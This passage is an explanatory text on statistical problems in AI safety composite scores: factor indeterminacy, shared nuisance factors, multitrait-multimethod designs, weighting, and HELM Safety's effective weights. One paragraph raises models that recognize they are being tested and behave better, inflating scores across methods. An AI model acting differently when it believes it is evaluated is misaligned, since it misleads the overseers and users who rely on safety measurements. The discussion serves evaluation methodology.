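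Ying and colleagues propose an alternative test that does not assume the proxies depend linearly on the latent variable. They transform two of the proxies so that each responds to the latent variable exactly as a third proxy does. If a single latent variable accounts for all the dependence among the proxies, the third proxy and the two transformed ones should have equal averages at every value of the fourth. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a set of scores can pass the test even when the single-variable explanation is wrong. When they applied the test to attitudes towards four kinds of dishonest behaviour in the World Values Survey, the result supported one common factor, which they interpret as honesty. That interpretation comes from the survey questions and earlier theory about honesty, and the statistics would be the same if the factor were respect for the law.

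### Why a model's own factor score remains uncertain

Suppose an evaluator somehow knows the loadings exactly and has the right name for the factor. The value of η for one particular model is still uncertain, because three noisy scores do not determine it. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, analyses this problem, which psychologists call *factor indeterminacy*. With one factor and independent errors, the squared correlation between η and its best linear estimate is

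ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²)

For loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, S is 7.0 and ρ² is 0.875. The remaining eighth of the variance in η has nothing to do with the three scores. An analyst could fill that eighth with any suitable random variable and get a factor that fits all the equations, then reverse the sign of the filling and get another. These two factors correlate at

2ρ² − 1 = 0.75

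and no two valid factors can correlate less than that. Weaker proxies make the problem much worse. Three loadings of 0.5 give S = 1 and ρ² = 0.5, so the minimum correlation is zero. Two completely unrelated rankings of the models could then both be rankings on "the factor".

The mathematician Edwin Wilson raised this objection in his review of Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence, and psychologists have argued about it on and off since. In the 1980s David Bartholomew held that it was ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved value, which an analyst can report as a probability distribution. Michael Maraun replied in 1996 that the problem goes beyond uncertainty about one value, because many different variables equally satisfy the definition of the factor. Peeters agrees with Maraun that the probability distribution does not resolve the problem. Both views have the same practical consequence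 for someone comparing chatbots. With ρ² = 0.875, a 95% interval for a model's factor score extends about 0.7 standard deviations either way, before any error in estimating the loadings, and many neighbours on a leaderboard will be closer together than that.

Peeters also proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of proxies grows without limit, provided they all fit the same factor model. An evaluator with thousands of suitable test questions may therefore be able to determine a factor very precisely, but it can still be a factor other than the target.

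### The same correlations from a different cause

Let T be the target, such as how rarely a model gives dangerous help in real use. Let N be a shared nuisance factor, something other than the target that moves several proxies together. N could be how strongly a model reacts to alarming words. A model that reacts strongly will refuse the blunt requests in a benchmark, but it may help a criminal who phrases the request innocently. N could also be general capability. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which simple factor models of benchmark scores tended to track model size.

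Give T and N a variance of 1 and make them independent, and let every standardized proxy be

xᵢ = aT + bN + eᵢ

where each error is independent of everything else and has variance 1 − a² − b². The correlation between any two proxies is then a² + b². Three quite different worlds produce the same figure:

| a (weight on the target) | b (weight on the nuisance) | Correlation between any two proxies | Apparent loading | Correlation of a five-proxy mean with T |
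|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last column comes from the variance of the mean. Averaging k proxies leaves aT + bN unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so

corr(C, T) = a / √(a² + b² + (1 − a² − b²)/k)

With k = 5 the denominator is √(0.64 + 0.36/5), or about 0.84, in all three rows. Dividing 0.8, 0.6 and 0 by it gives 0.95, 0.71 and 0.

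In the top row the composite is an excellent measure of the target, and in the bottom row it is worthless. An analyst who had only the scores could not tell which row was true. A one-factor model fits all three rows perfectly, with the same loading of 0.8 on every proxy. The tetrad products all equal 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.4096, so the proxies also pass the tetrad test. If the variables are normally distributed, the proxies have the same joint distribution in every row, so testing any number of additional AI models would not help.

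The analyst has identified the mixture F = (aT + bN)/0.8. F is the target itself in the top row, correlates with it at 0.75 in the middle row, and is pure nuisance in the bottom row. The evaluator needs to know the correlation between F and the target, but the proxies don't determine it. Adding more proxies of the same kind only improves the estimate of F, so in the middle row the composite's correlation with the target cannot exceed 0.75.

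The example is a worst case in one respect, because every proxy contains the target and the nuisance in the same proportion. If the proportions vary, the data may show that one factor is not enough. Suppose two proxies have weights of (0.8, 0) on the two factors and two have (0.4, 0.69). Each matching pair correlates at 0.64, and every mixed pair correlates at 0.32. One tetrad product is then 0.41 and the other two are 0.10, whereas a single factor would make all three equal. The evaluator can conclude that at least two factors affect the scores, but still has to decide which of them is safety.

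Such variation is less likely when the tests resemble each other. If the same judge marks five sets of blunt requests in English, wariness probably affects all five scores to a similar degree, and so do the judge's habits. The scores would also be highly correlated, which an evaluator might offer as proof of validity.

### What the general theorems assume

So far the argument has mostly used linear relationships and correlations. Stronger theorems use the full distribution of the scores and make weaker assumptions about its shape, so the counterexample may not apply to them.

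In the simplest case, the latent variable has a few distinct classes. Suppose every model is either careful or careless and passes or fails each of three tests. Within each class, passing one test is unrelated to passing another. The three results can combine in eight patterns, whose proportions add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of careful models and three pass rates for each class. Two tests would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

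Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s guarantees one under certain conditions. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) uses it to show that three conditionally independent variables identify the classes, their sizes and their pass rates, outside a set of exceptional values. One exception is when a test has the same pass rate in both classes, so it can't help to separate them. Even outside these exceptions, the data could show that 30% of models belong to one class, but someone would still have to decide which class is the careful one.

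Yingyao Hu and Susanne Schennach extended this approach in 2008 to latent variables that vary continuously. Deaner (2023), in *Controlling for Latent Confounding with Triple Proxies*, restates their assumptions. Apart from a technical condition on the distributions, they come to this in plain words:

- Once the latent variable is fixed, the three proxies are independent.
- Two of the proxies are informative enough that no two different distributions of the latent variable could look the same through them.
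- Any change in the latent variable changes the distribution of the third proxy, which may be as crude as a pass or fail.
- At least one proxy has a known relation to the latent variable, for example because it is correct on average.

The last assumption lets the analyst recover the actual values of the latent variable. Without it, the analyst can recover them only up to an arbitrary relabelling, which might even put the safest models in the middle. But in a safety evaluation this assumption is close to what is in dispute, because it requires a benchmark already known to give the right rate of harm on average. An evaluator who had such a benchmark would have much less need of a composite.

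The independence assumption rules out the counterexample. In the middle row of the table, the proxies are independent once F is fixed, so the theorem applies to F and recovers it. They are not independent once T is fixed, because models with the same T still differ in N, which affects all the proxies. Among such models, any two proxies have a covariance of 0.53², or about 0.28, so the theorem does not apply to T.

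Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification*, generalize these results to several latent variables. Each latent variable needs its own three proxies. Conditional on that latent variable and any other observed variables in the model, the three proxies must be independent of the other latent variables and their proxies. A benchmark that depends on both safety and wariness therefore can't be one of the three proxies for either, so the analyst would need three benchmarks that depend only on safety and three that depend only on wariness. Guo and colleagues also need an extra assumption to attach the right labels to the latent values.

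### Finding a causal effect without measuring the latent variable

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need to know the latent variable's distribution. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether output filters reduce serious incidents. Cautious companies are more likely to install filters, but would have fewer incidents even without them. Caution is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can observe it directly.

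*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) proves that two proxies for the confounder can be enough to identify a causal effect. One proxy, Z, may be linked to the outcome only through the confounder and the treatment. The other, W, may be linked to the treatment and to Z only through the confounder. Both must also carry enough information about the confounder. In this example, Z might be whether the company has a large compliance department, and W might be whether it publishes its incident reports promptly.

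With yes-or-no variables the calculation is short. Say that half of all companies report promptly. Among companies with filters, 74% of those with a large department do so, against 44% of the rest. Their incident rates are 12% and 22%. The method finds the weights that would bring prompt reporting back to its overall level of 50%:

0.2 × 74% + 0.8 × 44% = 50%

It then applies the same weights to the incident rates:

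0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 22% = 20%

If every company had a filter, 20% would have an incident. If four in five companies with filters have a large department, the raw incident rate among all companies with filters would be only 14%, because cautious companies are overrepresented. Repeating the calculation for companies without filters gives the other rate needed for the comparison.

The regulator never learns how accurately prompt reporting reflects caution. Miao and colleagues show that the answer doesn't depend on this accuracy, which two proxies generally don't identify. Deaner compares this approach with using three proxies and finds that neither set of assumptions includes the other. Unlike two proxies, three can also show how much the effect varies between levels of the confounder.

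The two-proxy result helps anyone studying a safety measure, but it doesn't validate the composite. The regulator can estimate the effect of filters across all companies but not how cautious any one company is, and a buyer choosing between two chatbots needs a score for each.

### What would break the tie

To distinguish the three rows of the table, the evaluator needs information about the target that is not affected by N, such as scores on a benchmark known to be free of this nuisance. If this clean proxy is cT plus independent error, its correlation with each of the original proxies is ac. A correlation of zero would mean that either the original proxies or the clean proxy fail to measure the target at all. A correlation of 0.30 would show that a is at least 0.30, since c cannot exceed 1. That correlation alone would not distinguish the top row from the middle one, because it fits both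 a = 0.8 with c = 0.375 and a = 0.6 with c = 0.5.

Two clean measures with independent errors settle the matter, because the formula for three proxies then applies to the target itself. They could be observed outcomes, such as confirmed incidents after release and an independent audit of real conversations. Suppose these two correlate with each other at 0.30, and with a benchmark at 0.30 and 0.36. Then

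a² = 0.30 × 0.36 / 0.30 = 0.36

and a is 0.6, which is the middle row. In the top row the benchmark would have correlated with the two outcomes at 0.40 and 0.48, and in the bottom row at zero.

Justifying the word "clean" is harder than doing the arithmetic. If auditors use the same automated judge as the benchmark, or if companies that train their models to pass benchmarks also report fewer of their incidents, N affects the correlations again. No statistic computed from these correlations alone can rule that out, so the evaluator has to argue from how the incidents came to light and who marked the conversations.

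### Crossing traits with methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more systematic approach in 1959, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. If the scores reflect the traits, scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, and scores for different traits shouldn't correlate merely because they come from the same method.

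*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's main criteria. The highest correlations in the matrix should be the reliabilities, which compare a measure with itself. Correlations between different methods for the same trait should be clearly above zero, preferably moderate or high, and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The study summarizes these criteria as requiring that traits matter more than methods.

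A version for AI safety could start with two traits, refusal of dangerous requests and honesty under pressure, and three methods:

| Method | Refusal of dangerous requests | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts marked by an automated judge | Ask for help with a fraud | Press the model to repeat a falsehood |
| Agent tasks checked against computer logs | Assign a task that requires committing the fraud | Reward the model for hiding a failed result |
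| Long conversations rated by human specialists | Build up to the request over many turns | Argue with the model over many turns |

Each model in the study gets six scores, which have 15 pairwise correlations across models: six between different methods for the same trait, three between different traits under the same method, and six between scores that differ in both. Two hypothetical cases illustrate possible results. In both, the traits correlate at 0.3. In the first, each score loads 0.7 on its trait and 0.5 on its method. In the second, the loadings are 0.4 and 0.75.

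| Pair of scores | Traits matter more | Methods matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who used only the automated judge would see a single correlation, either 0.40 or 0.61. The higher figure comes from the case where the scores mostly reflect the judge, even though it looks like better evidence for one underlying safety trait. The evaluator could discover this only by comparing results across methods.

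Existing composites rarely let us separate the effect of the trait being measured from the effect of the scoring method. In HELM Safety, BBQ differs from the four judged benchmarks in both trait and method. If BBQ correlates weakly with the other four, the reason could be the trait, the method or both. Adding an answer-key test of refusal and a judged test of bias would begin to separate them.

Replacing one automated judge with another is a weaker remedy. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared verdicts from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B across a set of safety benchmarks. The judges agreed less on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and on ToxiGen, which concerns demographic groups, which the paper attributes to replies that mix refusal with compliance. When judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret. Both judges are language models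 with similar training data and possibly similar blind spots, so they are hardly independent methods.

### Attempts with language models

Most researchers who have applied the design to language models have studied personality rather than safety. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two standard questionnaires that cover the same five traits. It counted a trait as distinct only if the correlation between the two questionnaires on that trait exceeded the correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. This threshold is demanding, but the two methods are very similar. In both, the model rates statements about itself, so a habit of agreeing with statements could affect both sets of scores.

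*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated the models' self-descriptions with a standard personality questionnaire, and then with ratings of 2,500 replies to prompts that called for behaviour. People recruited online and automated judges rated the replies, but no automated judge rated replies from its own provider's models. The paper found a gap between the self-descriptions and the behaviour, which questionnaires alone could not have revealed. However, 25 models is a small sample for this purpose. A correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, so many comparisons in a full correlation matrix would be inconclusive.

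*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the shortage of models by studying personas, which are characters that a model plays on instruction. It measured six personality traits in three ways: a questionnaire the persona filled in about itself, its choices between fixed options in 30 situations, and its open-ended written answers, which another model marked. A lookup table scored the fixed options, so no judge could influence those scores. The personas were 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and 200 built from two collections of real chats.

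Scores for the same trait agreed across the three methods more than scores for different traits did in 68% of tests for the well-known personas, and in 75% and 63% of tests for the two chat collections. This suggests the traits are at least partly distinct, since a response style that raised or lowered all six together would not produce this pattern. In the other 25% to 37% of tests, however, different traits agreed at least as much. For the 75 well-known personas, the scores also correlated with personality ratings from an online community, at 0.62 for the questionnaire, 0.57 for the fixed choices and 0.52 for the free answers.

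Sakhawat and colleagues propose a more general plan, in which evaluators vary the method by paraphrasing a prompt, translating it, assigning the model a role or extending the conversation. They then treat each observed shift in the model's answers as the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and random error. If the answers change a lot under translation but little under paraphrasing, for example, they would attribute the instability to translation rather than to the model in general. They group nine existing metrics under the headings of stability, alignment and breadth of viewpoint.

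However, *Coordinates of Capability* proposes a framework without reporting a matrix of measured correlations. One observed shift can't determine three unknown terms without further assumptions, so the decomposition can't separate them until someone collects the crossed data. The framework also excludes logic, arithmetic and executable code, because changing one character can reverse the meaning in them. That would leave out many agent tasks in which a model could do damage. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the software that converts text into coordinates, and that filling in the matrix takes substantial resources.

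Even a well-designed matrix can't separate the target from a confound that affects every method. Zhang and colleagues concede that their checks can't separate a persona's own traits from the style of the model playing it, because the same model produced all three sets of answers. Safety tests have an equivalent problem when a model can tell that it is being evaluated and behaves better as a result. Its scores for both honesty and refusal would improve on single prompts, agent tasks and long conversations. If models differ in how well they detect tests, all 15 correlations would rise, and the matrix would appear to show one general safety trait.

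## Do more proxies or better weights make a composite more valid?

Adding tests to a composite or reweighting the existing ones can make it more valid, but how much depends on the errors the tests share. For instance, if every model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, a composite of twenty tests will contain that distortion just as a composite of five does.

### What averaging removes

Take k standardized proxies whose pairs have an average correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances that average r. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their mean:

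Var(C) = [k + k(k − 1)r] / k² = r + (1 − r)/k

The first term, r, comes from whatever the proxies share, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The second comes from what is peculiar to each proxy, and it shrinks as k grows. If everything peculiar to a proxy is random error, the reliability of the mean is the shared part divided by the total:

reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, applies the same idea to the scores themselves:

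α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the components' variances / variance of their sum)

If k proxies are standardized and their mean correlation is r, their variances add up to k and the variance of their sum is k(1 + (k − 1)r), so Cronbach's alpha reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula. Alpha counts everything the proxies share as signal and everything else as error, but either assumption can be false.

Consider again the proxies that have a weight of 0.6 on the target and 0.53 on a shared nuisance factor, and so correlate with each other at 0.64. The correlation of their mean with the target is

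corr(C, T) = 0.6 / √(0.64 + 0.36/k) = 0.75 × √reliability

Proxies with the same two weights correlate with each other at only 0.36 if each has its own nuisance factor, unrelated to the others, because they share only the target. For example, one test might depend on a model's reaction to alarming words, another on its skill with computer tools, and a third on the habits of a particular judge.

| Number of proxies | Same nuisance: alpha | Same nuisance: correlation with target | Separate nuisances: alpha | Separate nuisances: correlation with target |
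|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

When proxies share a nuisance factor, going from five to twenty raises Cronbach's alpha from 0.90 to 0.97 but raises the correlation with the target by only 0.03. Five proxies with separate nuisance factors correlate much more strongly with the target than twenty with a shared one but have a lower alpha, so an evaluator who selected tests for high alpha would choose the less valid set. If safety is a sum of separate harms, alpha matters even less, because the harms need not correlate.

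Measurements of AI agents show how quickly similar tasks become redundant. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) collected results for 16 systems on 5,896 tasks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance between systems as possible. It explained 32.0% of the variance across single tasks but 67.1% across whole benchmarks, as the variance formula would predict, because averaging the tasks within a benchmark removes much of what is peculiar to each. A few well-chosen tasks from a benchmark could also approximate its full ranking of the systems, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.99 depending on the benchmark. However, the paper chose those tasks with hindsight, and an evaluator could not have identified them in advance. These are tests of capability, but a safety evaluator who adds another thousand blunt requests to a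 set of blunt requests should expect to learn similarly little.

Adding a proxy can also make a composite worse. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gives a general formula for how well a mean predicts an outcome Y. If the proxies correlate with Y at c on average,

corr(C, Y) = c / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

The denominator cannot exceed 1, so if every proxy correlates positively with the outcome, their mean correlates with it at least as strongly as the proxies do on average. The mean can still do worse than the best proxy. Suppose one test correlates with serious incidents at 0.8, four others do so at only 0.1, and all five tests correlate with each other at 0.2. The average c is 0.24, so the composite correlates with incidents at 0.24/0.6 = 0.40, half the correlation of the best test alone.

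### Why equal weights often do well

A composite can give the good test more weight by using regression to find the weights that best predict an observed outcome. In many practical problems, equal weights have predicted new cases nearly as well as regression weights, or better.

Dawes compared predictions made by human judgement, by equal weights on standardized variables, and by regression weights tested on cases that were not used to calculate them. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the outcome in three of his examples.

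| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 Illinois graduate students, 10 variables) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers (111 Oregon graduate students, 3 variables) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression weights were clearly better only in the largest sample. With few cases, regression fits chance variation as well as real patterns. Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases per variable before trusting regression weights over equal ones. For the five components of HELM Safety, that would mean 75 to 100 models with measured outcomes, and closely related models would count for less than independent ones.

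Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains mathematically why equal weights lose so little. Suppose there are k standardized, uncorrelated proxies, and the best weight for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Using 0.5 for all of them puts each weight off by at most 0.25, and the loss depends on the square of that error. Wainer puts the expected loss at less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. Averaging the squared error over his stated range gives k/48 instead, but that is still only about 6% for three proxies.

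Equal weights have another advantage for AI safety, where outcomes are hard to observe. Fitting regression weights requires outcome data, but computing an equally weighted mean requires only a belief about whether each proxy rises or falls with safety. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. He cites a study in which doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. This supports using a published formula rather than asking reviewers to weigh dozens of indicators in their heads, as the AI Safety Index does within each domain. However, the Index's reviewers are judging company conduct, so there is no single outcome to check their judgements against.

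The defence of equal weights has conditions. The proxies must point the same way, so that a higher score on any of them means more of the target, and they should correlate positively with each other. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that different weightings then give similar results. For two uncorrelated standardized proxies, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. But if X and Y correlate at −0.8, the same two sums don't correlate at all:

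cov(X + 2Y, 2X + Y) = 4 + 5 × (−0.8) = 0

If one test in a safety composite rewards refusing harmful requests and another rewards answering harmless ones, a more cautious model may gain on the first and lose on the second. The choice of weights would then decide the ranking. Wainer advises discarding any variable whose direction is unclear.

Equal weighting makes sense only after the component scores are standardized, as Dawes emphasizes. HELM Safety averages raw scores, so his defense of equal weights does not cover it.

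### Weights from statistics and from experts

Changing the weights can't remove a nuisance factor if every proxy mixes it with the target in the same proportion. In the example with a ceiling of 0.75, the shared part is the same mixture under any positive weights, so the ceiling doesn't change. Weights can help when the proportions differ. For example, if the evaluator can also measure the nuisance factor N directly, subtracting 0.53N from the mean of the five proxies raises its correlation with the target from 0.71 to 0.91, even though N is unrelated to the target. Fitting the weights by regression on a trustworthy outcome could give N this negative weight. Wainer recommends examining such weights closely, because in a small sample they may be due to chance.

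Principal component analysis can set weights without outcome data, but it can't identify which part of the variance matters. If all the proxies correlate equally, it gives them equal weights, which is no improvement on a simple average. If their variances differ, it gives more weight to the ones that vary most. Applied to the raw HELM Safety scores of the six models in the table below, it would give HarmBench 83% of the total weight, even if the differences on HarmBench came entirely from a judge's quirks. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that weights chosen this way don't reflect what is supposed to count in an index and are hard to explain. The compilers of one index of product-market regulation dropped the method in favour of a simpler one.

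Expert weights can reflect values, such as the view that helping with a nerve agent is far worse than telling an insulting joke. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes a common procedure in which each expert distributes a fixed budget of points among the components. It works best with at most 10 to 12 components, because experts struggle to divide the points among more. The handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones.

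Weighting tests equally may also weight topics unequally. Four of HELM Safety's five components mainly test how a model handles requests that are harmful or sound harmful, and only BBQ is dedicated to social bias. Bias therefore gets 20% of the weight and request handling gets 80%. The AI Safety Index avoids part of this problem by averaging within each domain before averaging the domains.

Whether overlapping components should get less weight depends on what the composite is meant to measure. The OECD handbook gives the example of two indicators of how ready businesses are for online trade, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which correlated at 0.88 in 2003. Reducing their weights would avoid double counting if both measure the same thing, but there would be no double counting if the index is meant to cover two distinct steps. The handbook therefore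 advises looking at what the indicators mean as well as how they correlate. Two refusal tests that correlate at 0.88 would be useful repeat measurements of one tendency, but counting both in full in a sum of harms would give that tendency twice the intended weight.

### How much each component really counts

Even when experts agree on the weights, the components may not influence the composite in those proportions. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, giving each a weight of one third. The scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then explain 78% of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration explain 11% each. Standardizing the scores would equalize their influence, but not if teaching and administration were correlated. With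 a correlation of 0.7 between them, each would have a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications.

The *effective weight* of a component is its share of the total's variance:

effective weight of component i = cov(wᵢxᵢ, C) / Var(C)

These shares always add up to 1. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet from November 2025 contains the HELM Safety scores needed to calculate them for six models:

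| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
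| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |
| **Formal weight** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| **Effective weight** | 82.2% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% | |

Using the sum of the five scores instead of their mean simplifies the calculation and gives the same shares. GPT-5 is 0.30 above average on HarmBench and 0.347 above average on the sum, and the product is 0.104. These products add up to 0.327 over all six models. The squared deviations of the sum from its average add up to 0.397, so HarmBench's share of the variance is 0.327/0.397, or 0.82.

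HarmBench has such a large share because its scores differ by up to 0.58, while those on the other tests differ by at most 0.08. The composite ranks the models in the same order as HarmBench alone, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are one point apart on HarmBench.

Effective weights depend on which models are in the table. Kaiyom and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo models did poorly on BBQ and that Mixtral did poorly on SimpleSafetyTests, so those tests would have contributed more in a table that included those models. A nearly saturated test can also still reveal an unusually poor result. If a new model scored 0.50 on BBQ, its mean would fall by nearly 0.1. HarmBench's dominance is therefore not an error in the formula, but it does mean that differences between these six means don't reflect the five tests about equally.

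Standardizing the five scores would equalize their variances but magnify small differences on XSTest. The standard deviation on HarmBench is about 18 times that on XSTest, so one point on XSTest would count as much as about 18 points on HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost match Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a mean of 0.526 standard deviations above average to Claude's 0.530, despite scoring 27 points lower on HarmBench. Much of its gain would come from a three-point lead on XSTest, or about 14 of that test's 450 prompts.

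Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights because a component that correlates negatively with the rest can have a negative weight, which makes no sense as a share of variance, and because the formula captures only linear relationships. They prefer the *main effect*, the proportion by which the variance of the composite would fall on average if one component were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the component and the composite. It is 0.99 for HarmBench, 0.67 for SimpleSafetyTests, 0.49 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.35 for BBQ, and 0.01 for XSTest. Main effects do not add up to 1 when components correlate, because the variance they share is counted more than once. HarmBench ranks first and XSTest last on both measures, although estimates from six models are rough.

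Published university rankings have similar discrepancies. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10% and the teacher-to-student ratio had 20%. Paruolo and colleagues estimate main effects of 0.54 and 0.20, so the component with half the weight had more than twice the influence. They also looked for weights that would give each component the influence that publishers said it should have. For most of the indices they examined, no set of non-negative weights could do this, because of how the components correlated.

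### Can good scores offset a dangerous one?

Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench, but its mean was 0.838 because it did well on everything else. In a weighted arithmetic mean, gains on one test offset losses on another at a fixed rate. With HELM Safety's equal weights, a ten-point gain on social bias cancels a ten-point loss on harmful requests.

A geometric mean makes it harder to offset a low score. It multiplies the k scores together and takes the kth root:

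G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ)^(1/k)

A model that scores 0.95 on four tests and 0.20 on a test of weapons requests has the same arithmetic mean, 0.80, as a model that scores 0.80 on all five. The first model's geometric mean is only 0.70, and perfect scores on the other four tests would raise it only to 0.72. According to the handbook, the geometric mean therefore gives countries a stronger incentive to improve where they are weakest, and the same would apply to AI developers.

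The geometric mean still penalizes low scores only mildly. Grok-4's would be 0.797, only four points below its arithmetic mean. It also barely changes when a pass rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, although that cuts failures by a factor of ten, which could matter enormously for a severe hazard. And a zero on any test makes the whole score zero, even if the test run itself malfunctioned.

Applying a geometric mean to failure rates would have the opposite of the intended effect. A chatbot that fails 0.1% of medical prompts and 40% of weapons prompts would get √(0.001 × 0.4) = 2%, while one that fails 5% of each would get 5%. The first would look safer because its low medical failure rate pulls down the mean. Evaluators must therefore use scores where higher means safer before multiplying them.

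A minimum rule gives each model its lowest score, so a high score on one test cannot offset a low score on another. It suits a case where any one serious weakness should block a release, but it treats a score of 0.65 as equally bad on every test. HarmBench is harder than the other four tests. In the six-model table, the minimum is the HarmBench score for every model except GPT-5, so the rule would discard nearly all the other scores.

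Random error also affects a minimum more than a mean. If a model's true score is 0.90 on every test, with a standard error of 0.03 on each, its lowest observed score will average about 0.87 with five tests and 0.84 with twenty. The model would seem less safe only because the composite included more tests. The publisher can avoid comparing tests of different difficulty by setting a separate minimum standard for each severe hazard and averaging only the remaining scores. It would then have to justify each standard and decide how to treat models whose scores are within the margin of error of a standard.

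### When a new model reorders the others

Another option is to combine the models' rankings on each test instead of their scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. A common rule ranks models by win rate, the proportion of head-to-head comparisons on the tests that a model wins. This prevents a test with widely spread scores from dominating, but it treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.50.

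Win rates can also depend on which other models are in the comparison. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models take nine tests:

| Number of tests | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Model 1, Model 2, Model 3 |
| 3 | Model 2, Model 3, Model 1 |
| 2 | Model 3, Model 1, Model 2 |

Models 1 and 2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, and Model 3 wins 7. If a fourth model is added and finishes directly behind Model 2 on every test, Model 2 gains nine wins and Model 1 gains six. Model 2 then leads Model 1 by 19 to 16, although neither model's test scores have changed. If the fourth model finishes directly behind Model 1 instead, Model 1 leads by 19 to 13. A developer could therefore improve its model's position by entering a slightly worse copy of it.

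No other way of combining the rankings avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule for three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, the rule must work for any set of rankings, no single test may determine the result, a model that beats another on every test must rank higher, and the order of two models must not depend on which other models are included. Win rates violate the last condition. A mean of raw scores satisfies it, because adding a model doesn't change the others' scores, but no longer does if the publisher rescales each test using the average and spread of the tested models' scores.

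Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable real rankings can be. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they started with the top fifth of models and searched for the selection of remaining models that would change the order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the available places or more.

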